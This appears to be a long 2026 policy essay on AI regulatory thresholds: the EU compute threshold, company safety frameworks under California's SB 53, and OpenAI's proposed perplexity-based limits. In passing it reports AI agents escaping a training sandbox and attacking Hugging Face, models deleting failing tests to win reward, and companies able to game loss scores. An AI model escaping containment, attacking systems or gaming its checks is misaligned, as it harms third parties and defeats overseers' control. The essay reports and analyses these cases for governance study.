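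In April 2026 the Commission still had not committed to changing the threshold, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. He expected tens of models to cross it in the coming months and described a tension between keeping the rules current and keeping them predictable. Predictability matters because companies plan large training runs well in advance and want to know which duties will apply when they finish.

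On July 8, 2026, legislators adopted Regulation 2026/1744, which postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems and changed dozens of other provisions but left the 10^25 figure in Article 51 unchanged. The text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), amends Articles 50 and 56 but none of the articles between them. In a list of all the Commission's delegated powers, the regulation does restate its power to change the figure, so the Commission can still update it.

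The figure was therefore the same on August 2, 2026, when the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the office can now evaluate models, restrict access to the EU market and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office sent providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Most companies meet their duties by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice, but the 2023 figure is still the starting point for deciding who has those duties.

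The update power did not keep the threshold current during its first two years. The Commission may act when a change is "necessary", but it has no deadline for reviewing the threshold or publishing its conclusion. California, in contrast, requires an annual report but grants no power to act on it. The Commission could also have defended either raising or lowering the threshold, and every option would have displeased someone. It had little to lose by leaving the number unchanged, because a company with a good case could still try to rebut the presumption.

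It may be too early to call this hardening. The figure is three years old, while the four-fifths rule is almost fifty, and officials might reasonably prefer to see a year of enforcement before deciding which models to exempt from the presumption. But the threshold already shows the sixth sign, because it has outlasted the state of the art it was meant to describe. It will also become harder to change once companies have built teams and procedures around the duties, because raising it would waste some of that work and lowering it would bring in companies that had planned on being exempt.

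### Whether companies train to stay below the line

Leading developers have as little reason to stay under 10^25 as under the American threshold. A medium-sized company whose model would finish at 1.05 × 10^25 has more reason to, as does a business modifying someone else's model near the one-third threshold. Either could avoid the systemic-risk duties by cutting its training data by a few percent, with little loss of quality.

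Epoch AI's figures cannot settle whether developers are avoiding the threshold. Six models on its list have training-compute estimates between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which suggests that several developers were not avoiding it, but they announced those models before the duties applied in August 2025. The estimates may also be wrong by a factor of two, so they can't distinguish a run of 9.8 × 10^24 from one of 1.1 × 10^25. The 2025 projections do not account for any effect of regulation on the number of models.

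The AI Office is better placed to find out whether companies deliberately keep training runs just below the threshold, but the notifications it receives won't be enough, because they cover only models that have crossed it or will. The office would have to ask providers for their technical documentation and look for a cluster of training runs slightly below 10^25. Even then, a company might have stopped there because it ran out of money, not to avoid the threshold.

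### Compute as a first filter

The EU's threshold is best defended by accepting most of these criticisms. In its guidelines, the Commission called training compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities". It still considered compute the most suitable basis for its 10^23 test, because the number combines model size and the amount of data, and providers can estimate it fairly easily. A small company can work out whether its model exceeds a threshold without commissioning tests.

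Compute also has advantages for regulators. Ansari describes it as detectable (large training runs need buildings full of chips and a lot of electricity), excludable (governments can restrict access to advanced chips) and quantifiable. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for dangerous abilities can only find dangers that somebody thought to test for.

In *Beyond Training*, Ansari argues that compute works as a "pre-screen" for models that deserve a closer look, but can't be the whole regime. The California working group reached a similar conclusion. He cites Hooker as a stronger critic, who considers compute thresholds shortsighted because the link between compute and risk is unstable. Her objection matters most when a law treats the threshold as decisive, and less when crossing it only starts an inquiry, because an inquiry can correct mistakes.

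On paper, the 10^25 threshold is only a first filter. A provider can rebut the presumption for a model above it, and the Commission can classify models below it the same way as those above. Both require enough staff to review the evidence. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 staff, and by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. With dozens of models already above the threshold and more added every month, a unit that size may have little time to assess rebuttals or search for dangerous smaller models, in which case most classifications would depend on the threshold alone.

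## Company safety frameworks that became enforceable

In California and the EU, compute thresholds determine which companies have heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework and following it. A safety framework is a company's own policy on which safeguards a model needs if it has certain dangerous abilities. Regulators enforce the framework, but the company chooses which abilities it covers, how to test for them and the level at which it must act, called the capability threshold.

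Company safety frameworks began as voluntary promises rather than regulatory guidance or law. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, proposed the idea, and Anthropic adopted the first framework in September 2023. OpenAI followed within a few months and Google DeepMind in May 2024.

### What triggers a safeguard

All three companies use if-then rules. If a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company should already have certain protections in place. The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), numbered 3.4 and effective since July 8, names four kinds of model that call for stronger protection:

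- one that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known chemical or biological weapons
- one that could replace the few world-leading specialists a well-funded team would need to design new weapons of this kind
- one with so much access and responsibility that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe more likely
- one that could do the work of all Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost, or double the pace of AI progress

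Anthropic's policy doesn't specify which tests count. Staff collect test results and other evidence in a Risk Report every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, then decide whether the evidence is good enough. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals' models posing similar risks anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve.

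OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks AI capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and self-improvement. Each area has a High and a Critical threshold. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches the High threshold, and during development of one that reaches Critical. A staff group, the Safety Advisory Group, makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide.

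Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets Critical Capability Levels, the points at which a model could cause severe harm unless Google adds protections. Google DeepMind (2025) describes running early-warning tests and then weighing all the evidence about a model. In April 2026 it added a second set, Tracked Capability Levels, in some areas. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new levels and a stricter security standard, but criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little outside accountability. The same criticism applies to Anthropic and OpenAI, whose own executives also decide whether a model has reached a threshold.

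### OpenAI's cyber threshold in practice

OpenAI's cyber thresholds show how a company turns a definition into a safeguard. OpenAI defines the thresholds in the tiers of its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written for regulators. A model reaches the middle tier, which corresponds to High, if it removes the obstacles that keep small groups from scaling up their attacks. It could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the work of finding useful software flaws and writing code to exploit them.

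Testing directly whether a model has crossed the threshold would mean carrying out real attacks, so OpenAI uses automated tests as proxies and decides beforehand which scores would suggest that a model may have crossed it. A low score can help rule this out, but a high score does not prove it. Suppose a company has 50 practice hacking problems and sets the warning score at 40. A model that solves 12 is probably not a dangerous attacker. A model that solves 45 may be one, or it may only be good at practice problems, which have known solutions and nobody defending the system. The company can then gather slower evidence, such as attempts by human experts, or treat the model as if it had crossed the threshold.

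In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that chief executive Sam Altman called the first to reach the High level for cybersecurity under the company's Preparedness Framework. Six months later, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for an unreleased model, Astra. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on several days of test results and expert opinion. A Critical model can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal. The framework then required OpenAI to have safeguards in place during Astra's development, not only at its release.

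OpenAI announced the finding a few weeks after AI agents running on its experimental models attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A threshold can trigger safeguards only after staff have run the tests and agreed on what the results mean. Until then, people inside the company may be using a dangerous model with weaker protections.

### What happens when a company cannot rule a threshold out

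Anthropic had faced the same uncertainty in May 2025. At the time, its policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels, and the third level, ASL-3, was for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic applied ASL-3 to its new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed this threshold, though it had not established that it had.

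Anthropic (2026) later described a "zone of ambiguity" around biological risks. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could not argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished.

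If a developer treats a model as over a threshold whenever it can't rule that out, the threshold is lower in practice. ASL-3 was written for models that gave significant help with a weapon, but Anthropic applied it when its evidence could no longer show that a model didn't. A developer following this precautionary rule must add safeguards until it has better evidence, whereas an employer with a borderline result on a typical pass mark, such as the four-fifths ratio, has a reason to stop asking questions.

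A company can keep to the rule only while it can afford the safeguards. Anthropic reported that it could implement ASL-3 on its own at reasonable cost but doubted that it could do the same at higher levels. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the strongest security standard, against the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible". Under its old policy, Anthropic would have had to stop if it could neither rule out that a model had reached a higher threshold nor build the matching safeguards.

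By early 2026 Anthropic was close to this problem with the automation of AI research too. On February 10 it reported that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed the threshold for this capability, but that ruling out a crossing was getting harder and required more subjective judgement (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

### How private promises gained legal force

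California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, made these frameworks legally binding. A large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it sets and tests thresholds for catastrophic risk, which safeguards it uses, and who is responsible. It must comply with the framework, review it every year, and publish any material changes within 30 days, with its reasons. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

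This fine is small for the companies concerned, since even the smallest that meets the law's revenue test takes in over $40 million a month. Delaying a model to finish a safeguard could easily cost more. In Parrillo's terms, the sanction, *S*, therefore matters less than the cost of a case, *C*, which includes handing over internal documents and worrying customers and investors.

SB 53 sets no capability threshold. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called its approach "very light-touch", and the law mostly draws on what companies already did. Anthropic had hoped legislators would do this when it wrote its first policy, and in a December 2025 post supporting the law it praised SB 53 for formalising practices that responsible developers already followed. This resembles Edelman's legal endogeneity, although here legislators borrowed from the companies openly. OpenAI lobbied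 against SB 53 in 2025, then asked California to strengthen it in August 2026. According to Fortune (2026), one expert thought stricter rules might also help OpenAI keep its lead over competitors.

New York's RAISE Act is due to impose a similar duty from January 1, 2027. When Governor Hochul signed it, her office announced a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents, compared with 15 days in California, and penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

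The EU reached the same result through a voluntary code. According to *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026), legislators did not change the AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk when they simplified the Act in summer 2026. The safety and security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a company can meet those duties. The chapter's central commitment is to write and implement a safety framework.

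Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that signs may rely on it to show that it meets its duties until official European standards exist. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission said its officials would focus on whether signatories keep to the Code, and might count their commitments in their favour when setting a fine. A company that does not sign has to prove compliance some other way and can expect more requests for information. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed, while Meta refused.

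Signing the Code does not fully protect a company, because the Commission can still find that it broke the Act. But the Code gives companies a reason to make their frameworks similar. In 2025 METR published a sample framework based mainly on the Code's safety chapter, with example wording and placeholders. Its summary starts with identifying risks, analysing them and deciding which to accept, and OpenAI's legal framework has sections in the same order. METR (2025) warned that the sample was not necessarily its idea of a good framework, but a company that wants to satisfy the AI Office quickly might adopt it anyway.

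The federal government has gone furthest in asking for outside checks, but the companies' commitments are still voluntary. On September 29, 2026, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

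The companies will therefore choose their auditors before anyone has published the standards. Auditors who start work in January will need something to check, and the available documents are the companies' frameworks, the EU Code and the NIST framework. These auditors may shape the federal standards by deciding what to check first, much as New York's auditors adopted the four-fifths ratio when the city didn't set a pass mark.

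A voluntary promise to the White House can also acquire some legal force without a new statute, because the Federal Trade Commission can treat a company's failure to keep a public promise as a deceptive practice. Duball reported in October, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, that the commission's inquiry into OpenAI and other developers was likely to escalate. Companies are still making new promises. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators with desks, company laptops and the freedom to publish what they find.

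### The complaint against OpenAI

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of breaking its own Preparedness Framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The framework called for special safeguards on models with High cyber ability, to guard against models deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project found no sign that OpenAI had put these safeguards in place before the release.

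OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" but argued that the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had explained this reading in the safety report it published with the model. Based on its tests and the judgment of its Safety Advisory Group, it had concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy. But it admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests.

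The Midas Project answered that an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, so OpenAI could not prove that the new one fell short. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. Before the dispute, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, had also treated the cyber threshold as the trigger for these safeguards. That supports the Midas Project's reading but does not prove what OpenAI's drafters meant.

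The dispute is about who may interpret a framework. If a company can settle an ambiguity in its own favour on the day it releases a model, the duty to follow the framework does little to constrain it. But if a company can be penalised under any outsider's interpretation, companies will publish fewer specific commitments. A court could ask whether OpenAI's interpretation was reasonable when it made the decision, and whether the company had explained it beforehand. OpenAI would have a stronger case on reasonableness than on prior explanation.

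No court has had the chance to rule on the alleged breach. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation at the time, and by early December 2026 it had announced no penalty or finding on the complaint. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, called the alleged breach embarrassing because the law requires so little. A company can choose its own safety plan and change it at any time, as long as it follows the current version and is honest about it.

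### Pass marks or looser promises

Once crossing a threshold has consequences, companies might treat it as a pass mark and tune their tests to stay just below it, as vendors did with the four-fifths ratio. Or they might rewrite the threshold more vaguely, so that nobody can show they crossed it. Companies date their revisions, so readers can check which changes came before SB 53 took effect.

| Date | Framework | Main changes | Direction |
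|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Overall argument replaces fixed tests; testing every six months instead of three | Looser |
| April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | High-risk models allowed with safeguards; room to match a rival's release | Looser |
| May 2025 | Anthropic 2.2 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Looser |
| September 2025 | Google 3.0 | Sharper definitions of critical levels | More specific |
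| *January 2026* | | *SB 53 takes effect* | |
| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | No promise to stop regardless of what rivals do | Looser |
| April 2026 | Google 3.1 | Tracked levels, stricter security standard, section on governance | Stricter |
| July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | Clearer limits on the AI research threshold; must disclose when it redacts a report | Mixed |

There is some evidence of hardening, mostly from before the law. Anthropic's first policy required tests every three months to keep its evidence fresh. The company found that this led teams to put frequent testing ahead of better testing, and in 2024 it reported that its latest tests had finished three days late. Anthropic then moved to six months and dropped fixed tests in favour of an overall argument that a model was far enough from the threshold. Developers have less to tune to when no score is decisive, but outsiders also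 find it harder to say that a company failed.

A subtler way for a company to avoid crossing a threshold is to redefine it. Anthropic revised the definition of its threshold for automated AI research in April 2026 and again in July. Suppose AI capabilities, measured by a combination of computing power and better algorithms, normally grow ninefold a year. Doubling that pace would mean two years' growth in one, or 81-fold. Now suppose a chip shortage would have cut growth to threefold, but AI systems speed up research enough to keep it at ninefold. AI has then doubled the pace compared with what it would otherwise have been. Under the July text, Anthropic would not count this as crossing the threshold, because the overall trend has not accelerated.

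Anthropic argues that the threshold should catch runaway improvement, and that a steady trend is some evidence that none has begun. This is a fair argument, but the company settled the question itself while it was becoming harder for it to rule out that the threshold had been reached, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it was clarifying the threshold or avoiding it.

Most of the loosening in the table came before SB 53, so fear of liability cannot explain it. Competition explains more. Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI's decision to allow High-risk models changed less than it sounds, because the old medium-risk limit applied after safeguards. In the same month that Anthropic activated ASL-3, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that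 ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that the weapons risk came mainly from users bypassing a model's protections, and that few employees could steal a model.

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy went furthest. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Anthropic now argues that if one careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead, or if every competitor near the frontier has strong safety measures, but both promises depend on evidence about competitors that Anthropic says it will often lack. It also stopped listing the controls that future models would need because it found such lists "overly rigid".

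SB 53's clearest effect seems to have been on which documents companies put their commitments in. Before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Anthropic wrote in a December 2025 post that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. Eight weeks after the law took effect, Anthropic openly dropped its best-known commitment and explained why. That commitment was in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which SB 53 does not require Anthropic to follow. The law's ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk probably still covers what Anthropic writes in that policy.

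OpenAI (2026) made the same split on May 28, less than four months after the Midas Project's complaint. It presented the Preparedness Framework as going beyond the law and the Frontier Governance Framework as the document that meets legal requirements. OpenAI's lawyers oversee changes to the Frontier Governance Framework, which is worded cautiously. Under it, OpenAI "may" consult outside experts and adopts "appropriate" safeguards, without tying a specific one to each tier. If the Midas Project brought the same complaint under this document, it would have much less to cite. The timing does not prove that the complaint caused the change, since OpenAI also needed a framework for the EU.

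The legal document does cover one subject, manipulation, that OpenAI had removed from the Preparedness Framework in April 2025, choosing to deal with it through its terms of service. The EU Code lists harmful manipulation among the risks that signatories must assess, so it is back in the 2026 document, but without tiers or a threshold and with a note that the approach is "exploratory".

Cautious wording in a safety framework may protect companies less than they expect, because prosecutors can also use other laws. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and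 constant oversight, and then missed signs that its agents had escaped. If the state wins on this basis, companies will have to worry about everything they tell the public about safety, including what they say outside their frameworks.

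## A capability limit based on perplexity

Each company's safety framework has its own thresholds, but in November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits that all the leading AI companies would share. The proposal is not binding, since it is not guidance, a statute or a company policy. Nobody has chosen a figure yet, so it is possible to examine the test before it can harden.

### What OpenAI proposed

On November 30 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, argued in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies should agree on evolving limits to how smart AI becomes relative to people. They also argued that a company should have to show that its safeguards are sufficient before it passes each successive threshold. The limits could loosen as safety techniques improve and as people themselves become more capable. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI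 Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that Altman and Brockman argued that even an AI with exactly the right goals might escape human control if it were far beyond human understanding.

To measure progress, they backed perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested it eight days earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). He wanted developers to promise not to cross "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" until they understood their models better and had better tools to monitor them. According to Stanciuc's *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026), he also wanted companies to agree on ways to check each other's safety claims.

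Altman and Brockman wrote that the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where that limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. They did offer some evidence that OpenAI would make sacrifices for safety, since it had paused work on its strongest models in September after one of its agents broke out of a training sandbox.

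### What perplexity measures

A language model starts its training by predicting the next token in a huge amount of text, a stage called pretraining. For each position, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. The model's "surprise" is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came. If it was certain and right, the surprise is zero. The average surprise over a test text of *N* tokens is called the loss, and perplexity is its exponential:

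loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ)

perplexity = e^loss

Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8. The surprises are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), so the loss is 0.77 and the perplexity is 2.15. The model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.15 equally likely tokens each time.

A loss of 0.90 gives a perplexity of 2.46, and a loss of 0.85 gives 2.34. The loss also determines how far the model could compress the text, and Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor. A million tokens would take up about 162 kilobytes at a loss of 0.90 and 153 at 0.85.

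OpenAI reports loss rather than perplexity. The loss values below come from The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) and overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), and the perplexities are calculated from them.

| Loss | Perplexity | Pachocki's description |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation |
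| 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | Models began to solve open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Forecast: further transformative abilities |

Perplexity has an advantage over training compute, the earlier proxy, because it reflects better algorithms as well as more chips. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) found that models of different sizes performed about equally well on a range of tasks if they had the same pretraining loss. Compute also seems to be becoming a less reliable sign of which models are at the frontier. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations each, including models that advanced the frontier, according to the Chinese outlet 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*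 (2026).

But the abilities in the table were matched to the losses only after the models existed. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Anyone who set a limit at 0.70 today could not say which danger it would prevent.

Perplexity is also a poor fit for OpenAI's first principle. Altman and Brockman want to limit how smart AI becomes relative to people, but the perplexity scale has no human reference point. Nobody knows what loss an expert programmer would get on OpenAI's test, so we can't tell from a loss of 0.70 how far a model is above or below human ability.

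### Why two companies' scores are hard to compare

The loss depends on the test text. OpenAI uses its own internal source code, which it keeps out of its training data, and Anthropic uses its own codebase. Code is repetitive, so a model that scores 0.9 on code might score 2 on a novel. Two codebases can also differ in programming languages and in how many comments they contain. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared.

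The average loss per token also depends on how software cuts the text into tokens. Suppose a model's total loss over a passage of 1,000 characters is 225 nats. If the software cuts the passage into 250 tokens, the average loss is 0.90 and the perplexity is 2.46. If it cuts the passage into 225 longer tokens, the average loss is 1.00 and the perplexity is 2.72, although the model has predicted the passage equally well. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters avoids this problem, because it gives 0.225 nats per character either way.

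This may already affect OpenAI's own curve, because OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the published figures do not correct for the change. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurement. Thezvi doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits its test set is small.

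To agree on a single test, companies would have to settle at least five things:

- which text to use, and how to keep it out of everyone's training data
- the unit, such as nats per character
- how much of the preceding text a model sees before each prediction, since more context usually lowers the loss
- which version of a model to test, and at what point in its training
- who runs the test

The text is probably the hardest to agree on. OpenAI will not want to give its source code to rivals, and a published test would soon end up in somebody's training data. An outside body could keep a secret text and run it on every company's models, but it would need access to unreleased models. It would also have to replace the text from time to time in case it leaked. Each replacement would shift the scale, so the body would have to retest older models to convert the old limit to the new text. The Rupture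 Brief notes that neither OpenAI essay mentions outside checks.

### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, answered on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve, which runs from the first Claude in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. He wrote that he was "eager to collaborate on shared measures for pacing", and Anthropic intends to share data with OpenAI and others. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he sees three drawbacks to basing a limit on it.

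**Loss misses much of what makes models capable.** After pretraining, companies improve their models with reinforcement learning, which the loss does not capture. Kaplan compared pretraining loss with Anthropic's internal index of overall capability. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
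| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

If companies had agreed on a limit of 0.89, it would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher on the index. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss, but their index scores rose from 130 to 133 to 140.

Measuring the loss again after reinforcement learning would not solve this. Reinforcement learning trains a model to work through a problem in many steps, check its work and use tools. The perplexity test measures only how well the model predicts the next token of existing text. Pachocki acknowledges in the essay that reasoning at length does not lower a model's perplexity.

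The capability index is Anthropic's own, but independent accounts describe the same trend. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* credits reinforcement learning with the large improvements in reasoning in o1, o3 and GPT-5. Thezvi points out that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same pretraining loss as GPT-4, a model almost three years older. A limit of 0.89 would have missed most of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025. It would catch more now, because OpenAI's pretraining has improved quickly again since GPT-5.3.

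Loss is easy to game, and a company close to the limit would want a worse score. The Chinese report *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (凤凰网, 2026) describes Kaplan's argument that a company could change its training method to raise the loss without weakening the model, and so avoid the limit at almost no cost.

A crude version of this trick takes one line of code. The company multiplies every probability the model gives by 0.95 and spreads the remaining 5% evenly over all possible tokens. The order of the model's guesses stays the same, but the loss rises by about 0.05, from 0.85 to 0.90. An inspector who could read the code would catch this, but it would be harder to catch a company that pretrained its model on code in an unusual format, so that the test text was unfamiliar to the model, and corrected this later in training.

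According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race* (2026), Pachocki prefers perplexity because he thinks ordinary benchmarks are open to interpretation and easy to game. He and Kaplan may both be right. A company can hardly make a model predict hidden text better than it is able to, but it can always make the model predict worse. Perplexity was therefore hard to fake while OpenAI used it privately to measure its models' ability. A ceiling would give companies a reason to make their models score worse, as Goodhart's law predicts. Kaplan's preferred measures share some of this weakness, since a model can underperform on those too.

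If a limit on loss stopped companies from improving pretraining beyond a certain point, they would put more effort into the later stage, reinforcement learning. Kaplan warned that this "may be a more dangerous path", because reinforcement learning rewards results. For example, if an automatic grader checks whether a repaired program passes its tests, a model can get the reward by deleting the failing tests, and training then makes it more likely to cheat that way again. Anthropic has thousands of these practice environments, and it has some evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

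Kaplan described his evidence as preliminary and circumstantial. Companies also moved heavily into reinforcement learning before anyone proposed a limit, so a ceiling on pretraining would strengthen an existing trend. The size of that effect would depend on what else the limit covered. Kaplan's objections apply mostly to a limit on loss alone, while Pachocki had asked for "other measurements" too.

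Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what worries OpenAI and Anthropic, but companies have no agreed test for any of them.

### What might harden and what might not

Many outsiders were glad to have the data, whatever they thought of the limit. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric to track and build limits around. Thezvi thought it a good candidate for one measure among several, and would start by tracking each company's own trend, without comparing companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomed OpenAI's release as a step toward a common measure.

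The most obvious risk is that people will remember the number and forget the rest. The German article *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (Cornelißen 2026), published the day after Pachocki's essay, opens by describing binding limits tied to perplexity, although he had asked only for promises. The opening also leaves out his "other measurements". Pachocki has also published a list that pairs losses with abilities, and 0.70 is a round number that a legislator could easily copy.

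The number could also enter official standards. Altman wrote that discussing perplexity could further the goals of the White House accord, whose minimum standards are due in January. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had already called in September for common measurements as part of national and international standards. If officials in a hurry applied 0.70 from OpenAI's scale to Anthropic, the number would mean something different on Anthropic's code.

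A limit would also have heavier consequences than the American compute threshold. A company that crosses 10^26 operations has to publish and report more, but one that reached an agreed loss would have to stop, so it would have far more reason to adjust its score.

Other features make hardening less likely. The companies have not chosen a figure, and as long as each one measures itself on its own code, one company's figure is of little use to another. Altman and Brockman also tied the limits to evidence about safeguards, so the companies would have to revisit a limit whenever that evidence changed. They would have a strong reason to do so, because an outdated limit would stop their work.

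That pressure could easily make the limit too soft. OpenAI describes limits that can loosen and has not proposed an outside checker, so each company might judge its own safeguards while its rivals waited to move ahead. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary that shares the title of OpenAI's post, called the proposal a fancy way of saying that "there are no limits". That goes a little too far, because Pachocki did attach the first limit to a condition, better monitoring of AI behaviour. But if the companies don't define "better" until after they reach the limit, they will be tempted to choose a standard that they already meet.

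## How guidance can be written to resist hardening

Nobody has drafted the limit that OpenAI proposed, and the federal standards for AI companies are not due until January 2027, so the people writing them can still influence how easily a figure hardens into a rigid target. Agencies have tried several ways to keep a test provisional. The easiest do little by themselves, and the more promising ones take up officials' time.

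### A statement that the text does not bind

Most agencies rely on a disclaimer that their guidance is not binding. The FDA's *Good guidance practices* (2019), a regulation dating from 2000, requires every guidance document to display one prominently. Staff must also avoid words such as "shall" and "must" unless describing an existing legal requirement.

Despite the disclaimers, some FDA staff have confused guidance with rules. A former senior lawyer there told Parrillo that about twice a month he had to remind officials not to enforce guidance as if it were a rule. Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre, said she was "always having to correct" staff about this, and found that lawyers grasped the difference more easily than scientists. She said it helped to put a policy office, staffed partly by lawyers, inside the division that reviews generic drugs, where it could train reviewers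 and step in when companies complained.

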